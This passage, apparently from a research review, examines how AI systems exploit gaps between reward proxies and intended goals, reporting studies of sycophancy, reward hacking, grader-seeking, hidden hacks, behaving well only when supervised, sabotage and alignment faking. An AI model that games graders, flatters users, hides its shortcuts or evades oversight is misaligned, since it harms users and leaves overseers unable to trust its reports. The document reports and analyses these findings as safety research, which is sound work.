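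OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users try new versions early. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and users' reactions looked good. It still described the ratings as often useful, and none of the changes it listed removed them from the reward.

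This case is valuable evidence because it comes from a real product whose developer had strong reasons to avoid the failure. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish a test that changed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI used its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, and its staff's impressions as stand-ins for the intended goal, but it did not measure whether the update had harmed anyone.

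### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured some of the effects on users. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the chosen posts, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven language models, including GPT-4o, still endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

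The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those whose actions had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those whose actions had been criticised.

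Across the experiments, participants also rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, trusted their source more, and were more willing to come back for advice. Training a chatbot on these ratings would therefore train it to make people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but didn't noticeably weaken its effect on them.

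Whether this counts as harm depends on who was in the wrong. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments are more convincing. Participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit's voters had found them in the wrong, and the effects were larger, with willingness to repair falling by 1.45 points in one experiment and 1.03 in the other. The voters are an imperfect authority, though, and may mostly reflect American norms.

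All three experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from the disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel like more effort and less satisfying.

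The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings, some of them moral. The AI adviser was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and mostly offered considerations that supported their initial leaning. Yet on average its advice moved them away from that leaning, which most experts surveyed had not expected. Making the adviser more sycophantic weakened this effect. Unlike participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, these people did not prefer more sycophantic advice.

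The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Flattering advice can be informative enough to be better than no advice and still be worse than frank advice, and Cheng and colleagues compared it only with frank advice. Moving away from an initial leaning is also a rough measure of choosing well, since the first instinct is sometimes right. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that sycophantic chatbots generally entrench people's views. It is weaker evidence that users' approval is a safe reward, because it reports an average, which can obscure harm to a small group, and the simulated therapist harmed 2 per cent of users.

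Real conversations suggest that serious harm is rare but that users may approve of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

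Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. In some of these conversations, Claude told people that a partner was "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for them to send word for word. A few users sent such messages and later returned to say they regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers saw only single conversations and mostly measured the potential for harm. They also note that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the users' approval may not be a mistake.

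### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies often use engagement, such as replying to a post, sharing it or lingering over it, as an even cruder sign of approval. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order, without saying which was which.

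Posts picked by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than posts in a plain chronological list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also gave readers a worse opinion of those opponents. Readers were only slightly more likely to want the posts Twitter picked (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the political ones less than the political posts in the chronological list (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the site, which was the company's usual measure of success.

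Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by people's answers, selecting the ten posts each person most wanted from the 20 or so they had seen. These posts were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

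The proxy in this study was whether people said they wanted to see more posts like the one shown. That answer is more considered than a click, but it doesn't measure well-being. The last result shows that a feed people endorse on reflection may still make them more hostile to the other side. The study also didn't follow anyone over time. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the ranking did not significantly affect users' hostility to the other side over periods of up to three months.

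### Whether better judgements can correct approval

Supporters of learning from judgement can fairly say that much of this evidence comes from poor judges. People were rating advice about their own lives, or were in a hurry, and they usually judged it immediately. Developers could instead recruit better judges, ask for their judgements later, and give them written principles.

Some evidence supports choosing different raters. Reddit's voters, who had no stake in the conflicts, condemned conduct that the language models endorsed, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with an update that ordinary users liked. Williams and colleagues add that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, rather than manipulation tailored to that person's weaknesses.

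Giving raters more time did not solve the problem for Wen and colleagues. In the first row of their table, the reward model learned from people with no time limit, yet training on it increased the persuasiveness of wrong answers as much as training on Chatbot Arena did. Raters with more time might still have caught the errors if they had judged the trained model's answers directly, since the people it misled had only three minutes. But a developer who uses a reward model loses that chance unless they keep collecting new judgements during training.

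Asking users for their judgements later would help with those who regretted sending Claude's messages, since they could withdraw their approval. It would help less with those who had come to believe in conspiracies. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so they might still have reported being satisfied a week later. Optimising for approval over a longer period could make matters worse, because it gives a system more time to change what people want. When Williams and colleagues trained on longer conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, but they attributed this to unstable training.

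Written principles have had some success. Training Claude on the examples it rewrote to fit its constitution, for instance, greatly reduced its unethical behaviour in fictional scenarios. Williams and colleagues tried using principles to correct users' ratings. They had GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training. One version used a prompt modelled on a constitution. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking test, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on the published tests but did little to improve its conduct as a therapist, even when this data made up three quarters of the training data.

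A reward model trained on broad principles can also fail to discourage replies that undermine the user's own judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that was more likely to undermine the user's judgement.

More specific corrections look more promising. Liu, Bo and colleagues repair a reward model by editing it directly. The reward models they studied represent each answer as a long list of numbers, h, and calculate its score by multiplying these by a list of weights, w, and adding up the results. HARVE looks at pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed answer, works out how h typically differs between the flawed and the good answers, and reduces the part of w that rewards this difference:

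w_new = w − α · P · w

Here P · w is the part of w that lies along the directions of those differences, and α sets how much of it to remove. Suppose h has only two numbers, for soundness and confident tone, with weights of 2 and 1.5. A good answer with values of 4 and 1 scores 9.5, and a flawed but confident one with values of 3 and 4 scores 12. The flawed answer differs from the good one by −1 in soundness and +3 in confidence, so the edit removes weight along that direction. With α = 1, both answers score the same. With α = 1.25, the weights become about 2.31 and 0.56, and the good answer scores 9.8 to the flawed one's 9.2.

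The method raised the share of correct choices on the targeted flaws from 46.5 to 82.9 per cent for the reward model that did worst on missing caveats, and hardly affected the other flaws. On a separate test, the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent. The method also needs examples of each flaw, so it can only target flaws that somebody has already noticed.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model for that search. During training, the language model compares replies that the reward model scored high with others that it scored low, and looks for flaws that only the high-scoring replies share. It describes each flaw in a sentence or two, so that a judge can check a single reply for it, and the system then penalises that flaw. If the language model finds no flaws, it is supposed to return an empty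 list, because penalising a real strength would do more harm than adding no penalty. Written principles can then respond to flaws that emerge during training, which a list fixed beforehand cannot do. But the system can penalise only the flaws that the language model recognises, and the model may miss a flaw that looks considerate, such as a chatbot asking whether someone really wants to travel in bad weather.

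## Do more capable systems exploit the gap more or less?

A more capable language model might catch a flaw like that, but it might also be better at learning to exploit it. The proxy gap could therefore shrink or grow as AI systems improve.

The optimistic prediction is that the gap narrows as systems become more capable. A crude program trained on users' ratings can't tell someone who wants comfort from someone who needs a warning, but a capable model has learned the difference from human writing, so it can fill in what the reward leaves out. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

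The pessimistic prediction is that the gap widens as systems become more capable, because they find more ways to score well without serving the goal. For example, a strong chatbot can work out which users want flattery and phrase it to sound like frank advice, rather than flattering everyone as a weak one might.

A system can know what people want without aiming at it, so better understanding doesn't guarantee less exploitation of the gap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example from a training run of OpenAI's model o3. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that a grader would reward even ones, and the model went with what the grader would reward instead of what the user had asked for. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this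 happens. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, reports a similar impression from using recent models, in which the part that converses and apologises for disobeying did not seem to control the part that writes code. The optimistic prediction holds only if training makes a system act on what it understands.

### Early experiments with faulty rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests. They trained agents from scratch in four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game) using nine faulty proxies. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agents could control their actions, and how accurately they could observe their surroundings.

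More capable agents usually earned more proxy reward. With five of the nine proxies, they also earned less true reward, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. For example, when the proxy was average speed, small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, but larger ones learned to block the slip road. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts phase transitions. A developer who tested only the small networks would have had little warning.

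The epidemic and traffic tasks involved real trade-offs between people's interests, but the agents had no concept of a commute or a livelihood. They could get better at scoring but not at understanding what anyone wanted, so the experiments could not have supported the optimistic prediction. Language models provide a fairer test. Gao and colleagues got a neutral result with them, finding that a model's size hardly changed the point at which over-optimisation began.

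### Language models in the gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid games released in 2017 to study unsafe behaviour in trained agents. Several keep two scores, a visible one that the agent can earn and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text so that language models could play them.

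The researchers first tested four models without any training on the games. The prompt gave the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, but not the aim. In Boat Race, which resembles CoastRunners, the agent earns visible points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the track. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow, even after it had written in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, and its hidden score was 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before acting, completed laps and scored 48.4, close to the maximum. Its counterpart without the long reasoning scored −9.1, which rose to 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

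This supports the optimistic prediction, since one model inferred the intended task from the layout and another did better once it knew the task. But good behavior did not always reflect understanding. In a game about accepting shutdown, the same reasoning model earned a near-perfect hidden score by walking into the tile that switches the agent off, which it had mistaken for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, all four played badly and showed no comparable gap between the visible and hidden scores. After training on Boat Race, the two largest earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones.

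In a game called Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is watching, but it always lowers the hidden score. In most runs, the model with 7 billion parameters reached a visible score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The model with 14 billion parameters reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped before the scores had settled. On these rounded figures, the gap is 15 points for both models, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower in the larger one.

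In the original game, reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and taking the shortcut while a supervisor is present loses 30. The supervisor is present about half the time, so an agent that always took the shortcut would lose an average of 15 points to penalties and could not average more than 35. The larger model's visible score of 40 therefore suggests that it avoided the shortcut when watched and took it otherwise. It served the designers' goal better than the smaller model did, but only under supervision.

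Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on that strategy before trying others. Prompts that told the model to question the obvious move only delayed this. Training worked well at every model size in another game, where the visible score was also the true one and the agent had to avoid lava whose position changed between training and testing.

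These were small models in very simple worlds, and the hidden score was exact, but the explanation could still apply to moral goals. A chatbot can already flatter, so it will produce flattery early in training and be rewarded for it. It may seldom give the patient, unwelcome advice that a user would value a year later, and an immediate rating wouldn't reward that advice anyway.

### Recognising what a faulty grader accepts

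In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) asked what a model learns before it starts to exploit a grader. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on 3,200 programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it always matches the right answer. They measured the real goal with a complete set of tests that they never used in training.

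At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether it could pass despite failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers. The model learned to answer the first question at about step 27, the second at step 47 and the third at step 103. Sustained exploitation, meaning that at least a quarter of the model's own solutions passed the faulty tests while failing the real task, began only at about step 164. That share eventually reached about 65 per cent.

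The model's reasoning about the exploits also changed. At step 40 it treated 82 per cent of the exploiting solutions in the fixed collection as correct. By step 200 it treated 14 per cent as correct and identified 74 per cent as failing the task. It had learned to recognise wrong answers, but it was submitting far more of them. Some of the early exploits may have been mistakes, but that explanation became less plausible as training went on.

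Under the same training, larger models exploited the tests much more often. The rate was 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent for one with 7 billion and 65 per cent for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues also measured recognition, meaning how often each model could answer all three questions well about an exploiting solution, and this rose from 10 to 62 to 78 per cent. Instruction tuning may explain part of the increase between the two larger models, because the 7-billion model's figures match those of a version without such tuning. Better recognition did not always come with more exploitation. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest recognition score, 82 per cent, but exploited the tests only 48 per cent of the time.

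The most informative experiment changed the reward partway through. At about step 180, when the model was exploiting the tests 40 per cent of the time, the researchers copied it and began rewarding the copy for passing the complete tests. Within 20 steps exploitation fell to 6 per cent, while recognition of the loopholes stayed at about 73 per cent. When they brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, exploitation took 22 steps to pass 25 per cent, compared with 164 the first time. The copy still knew about the loopholes, and the current reward determined whether it used them.

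The wording of the questions suggests that a loophole may exist, so a good answer shows only that the model can explain one when prompted. All of this also concerns code, where switching to a complete set of tests worked. Most moral goals have no equivalent remedy because they lack an answer key. Closing loopholes one at a time is more feasible, but when Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three, the model switched to the remaining one.

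### Models that aim at the grader

A model can exploit a reward without thinking about it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. The circling boat hacked its reward but wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers faking a test result but does the work properly because it decides that a grader would notice. A chatbot that gives honest advice only because it expects a grader to penalise flattery would also be doing this, and nobody could tell its motive from the advice.

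Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders. They started with versions of o3 that had no safety training, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as staff memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated code grader preferred one programming style and human users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system behaves, so the models had no examples to imitate.

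The contrast between grader and users matters because, if the documents had described only the grader's taste, a model might have adopted it on the assumption that users shared it. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time.

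On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions weren't simply easier to influence. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

Another test concerned honesty. The model could complete its coding task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

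| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The researchers usually compare such rates by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change. On that scale, the difference between the columns grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader would reward. It almost always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents said its developers wanted the task finished. When the documents reversed the two preferences, it usually broke its promise.

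This result applies to moral goals more directly than the others, because keeping a promise is a moral goal. It suggests that such a model could behave honestly if its grader reliably detects dishonesty, but would probably only appear honest if the grader rewards appearances. However, a broken promise is easy to detect, and the documents stated explicitly what the grader liked, whereas a chatbot in ordinary training would have to infer what its raters like. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did something similar when it identified the 2 per cent of users who would reward bad advice, though it may have done so without any concept of reward.

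Later versions of o3 were more capable, but they had also had more practice at satisfying graders, so the study can't fully separate the effects of capability and training. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One small project is weak evidence against the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seeking in every model.

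### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Frontier models train on many kinds of task, and this variety may affect whether they become reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a mathematical toy model, hypothesises one such pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

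A simplified example shows why. Suppose training lasts 12 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task, and each round doubles the strength of every strategy that helps in it. A skill specific to one task grows only in that task's rounds, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, grows in all of them. At the start, each task-specific skill is 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking.

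| Kinds of task | Doublings for each skill | Doublings for reward-seeking | Final strength, skill to reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 16 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 to 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | about equal |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 to 2 |

The more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. Enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. The starting point still matters, because a rarer strategy needs more variety to catch up. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* therefore focuses on the traits a model has before reinforcement learning begins, which developers can influence.

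The argument assumes that reward-seeking learned in one task carries over to others. If learning to please a code grader doesn't make a model more likely to think about graders when it gives medical advice, the advantage disappears. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* adds that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants generalises well too, since it helps in nearly every task with a decent grader. Training on varied tasks should therefore strengthen both this motive and reward-seeking.

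A reward-seeking model, which aims at the grader's verdict, and a model that aims at the user's interests score differently only when the grader is wrong. In those cases, the reward-seeking model scores higher, and training strengthens its reward-seeking. A grader that was always right would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't remove reward-seeking from a model that already has it.

Developers can also try to remove the conflict without fixing the grader. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so a model that takes it is still following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this can let models with well-meaning motives score almost as well as reward-seeking models. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects on the model's later behaviour.

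### What this implies for moral goals

The evidence favours the pessimistic prediction when developers train a system hard against a grader with consistent faults that the system can find. The best support comes from Beigi and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, because every model had the same training. The optimistic prediction has more support when the reward matches the goal, or when a system acts on its understanding of a task without having been trained on a proxy for it, as the reasoning model did in Boat Race.

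Moral goals usually put developers in the first situation, since the graders are people or models with known weaknesses, such as a liking for agreement. People's moral judgements may be harder to exploit than coding tests, because they vary, whereas a loophole in a set of tests earns reward every time. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the faulty tests with random rewards, the model's recognition of loopholes fell from 74 per cent to about 15 per cent, and exploitation fell to between 4 and 7 per cent. Inconsistent raters might likewise teach a chatbot less about how to exploit them, though they would also teach it less about the goal. But a chatbot can still learn to flatter raters if many of them like flattery.

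The best evidence for optimism about moral goals comes from rewarding good conduct directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The trained models improved on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on an open model with 20 billion parameters, which also became harder to lead astray with hostile role-play prompts. They found much weaker effects on two other models, and suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

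These results show that reinforcement learning can improve measured conduct well beyond the scenarios used in training, but the model's aim remains uncertain. A model that had learned to recognise what alignment graders reward could earn the same scores. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to models trained this way would help to distinguish such a model from one that aims to behave well. If a model stayed truthful after learning that its grader preferred comforting falsehoods, that would be good evidence that its understanding of honesty guides its behaviour.

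## Does a fall in visible cheating show that the gap is closing?

A model's motives are hard to test, so most evidence about whether developers are closing the proxy gap comes from counting how often models cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the group's scoring code. The models could recognize that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Cheating was still widespread a year later. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

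By December 2026, the newest models from two companies cheated very rarely on more ordinary tasks in an independent test. Training may now make these models do what people want more often, or it may mostly have removed the kinds of cheating that tests detect. Both could be partly true. The difference matters for moral goals because misconduct such as flattery is much harder to detect than a rigged test score.

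### Gray Swan's test

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December. The tracker gives each of 20 models a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

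An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, somebody asks the agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of software components that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Free space is easy to measure, but a proxy leaves out considerations like the other team's need for its file. This failure is more relevant to moral goals than most coding hacks because the agent harmed another team to get its result.

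| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

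An average doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 4 per cent if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5 the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact place in the ranking means little. But the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

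### Whether the low rates reflect better conduct

In Gray Swan's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The optimistic reading is that training against hacks works. If greater capability always led to more exploitation of the proxy gap, the newer models should have cheated more. Developers most likely found loopholes in their training tasks, closed them and penalised the cheating they recognised. But Gray Swan compared finished models, so its results can't show which change in training made the difference.

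*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more direct support. In its experiment, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in a smaller model, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and measured the result on public safety benchmarks, then tried to improve on it. Because the agents were deliberately optimising a measured score, the score might improve without any change in the model's conduct.

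The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised, in longer conversations designed to expose misconduct, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So optimising a safety score can improve conduct beyond the tests used in training. However, the agents worked only on faults that public benchmarks already measure. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because an objective benchmark could show whether a fix had worked, unlike tasks where human judges would miss errors.

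On a sceptical reading, a cheating rate is itself a measurement, and developers who try to lower it can turn it into a proxy. Suppose a model cheats in 20 runs out of 100 and its developer's checks catch 15 of these. Training then stops 10 of the 15 and changes the other 5 into cheating that the checks miss. The real rate falls from 20 per cent to 10, but the measured rate falls from 15 per cent to zero, so the developer will think the problem has gone.

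Choosing between versions can make cheating seem to fall even without such training. Suppose a company tests ten candidate versions that all really cheat in 8 per cent of runs, and the random error in each result has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten results will be about 5 per cent. If the company releases that version and publishes that result, it will seem to have made progress, but the low result is due to chance.

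An outside test protects against this, because a new measurement won't repeat the lucky error. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. These precautions make it unlikely that a company could have trained directly on the 25 scenarios. But companies can still train on similar ones, and a model may then behave well only in that kind of scenario.

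*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested Anthropic and OpenAI models on four scenarios and found that the amount of hacking was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence of how models behave with the many phrasings real users choose than of how they behave with the wordings tested.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that safety training might change what a reward-seeking model believes about its graders while leaving its values mostly unchanged. The version of o3 that kept a promise only when it thought its grader wanted honesty would have looked trustworthy in a test where the grader clearly wanted it.

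The fall in cheating is probably real for the kinds of task Gray Swan covers. The differences between models are large, the test items are private, and Chen and colleagues found that such improvements can carry over to new tests. It is much less certain how far the fall extends to cheating nobody has designed a test for.

### A penalty on the wrong thing

In an accident at Google, a measure improved while the conduct behind it got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and none of Google's production models came from it.

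During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Somebody who tracked only the terms would have missed these increases and concluded that the model was hacking much less.

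As a rough illustration, suppose the model hacked 100 times early in training and that number grew in line with those features, to 126. The number of hacks it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

A model's statements about its shortcuts can be a fair guide to its behaviour as long as no reward depends on them. The penalty in this run applied to those statements, so the model could avoid it by leaving them out. Rewarding a chatbot for adding caveats fails in the same way. If a developer penalised a chatbot for writing that a user would like a compliment, the chatbot might stop writing that but still give the compliment. To show that behaviour has improved, developers need at least one measure that they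 did not use in training.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

Cheating on a coding test does little direct harm, but several experiments have found that models that learn to cheat on such tests can go on to behave badly in other settings.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 artificial tasks that varied in how much harm a hack would do. Each task included a description of how the reward would be calculated. After training on examples of hacks that did minor harm, a model hacked far more often than before on tasks where a hack would do serious harm. Human checkers judged that 88 per cent of the hackable scenarios worked as intended, so faulty scenarios are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

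*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic with Redwood Research, studied the effect in real training tasks. The researchers first taught a model about possible hacks, through invented documents or prompts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own products. The model learned to hack pervasively. It also cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, even though the coding tasks rewarded none of this.

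The researchers then tried to undo the damage with ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as an agent. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have thought the training had succeeded. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacking.

Inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training, also removed most of the other misconduct, although the model went on hacking. This is probably because a model learns something about what kind of agent it is from what its actions mean. Similarly, a student who looks up answers in a closed-book exam might start to think of herself as a cheat, but she would have no reason to if the exam were open-book. In a related experiment summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model to imitate examples of hacking, using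 prompts that asked for the hacks, and the model did not learn to hack at all.

Inoculation limits the spread of cheating but doesn't close the proxy gap, because it leaves the faulty reward in place. It also seems to suit coding better than moral goals. A developer can tell a model that exploiting a particular set of tests is fine, because this hurts nobody. But if a developer told a companion chatbot during training that it could flatter lonely people, and went on rewarding flattery, the chatbot might well keep flattering them, which is the harm the developer wanted to avoid.

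A second Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), found a narrower kind of spread. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production tasks that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the task in hand. It seemed willing to do harm when that helped it score well on the current task.

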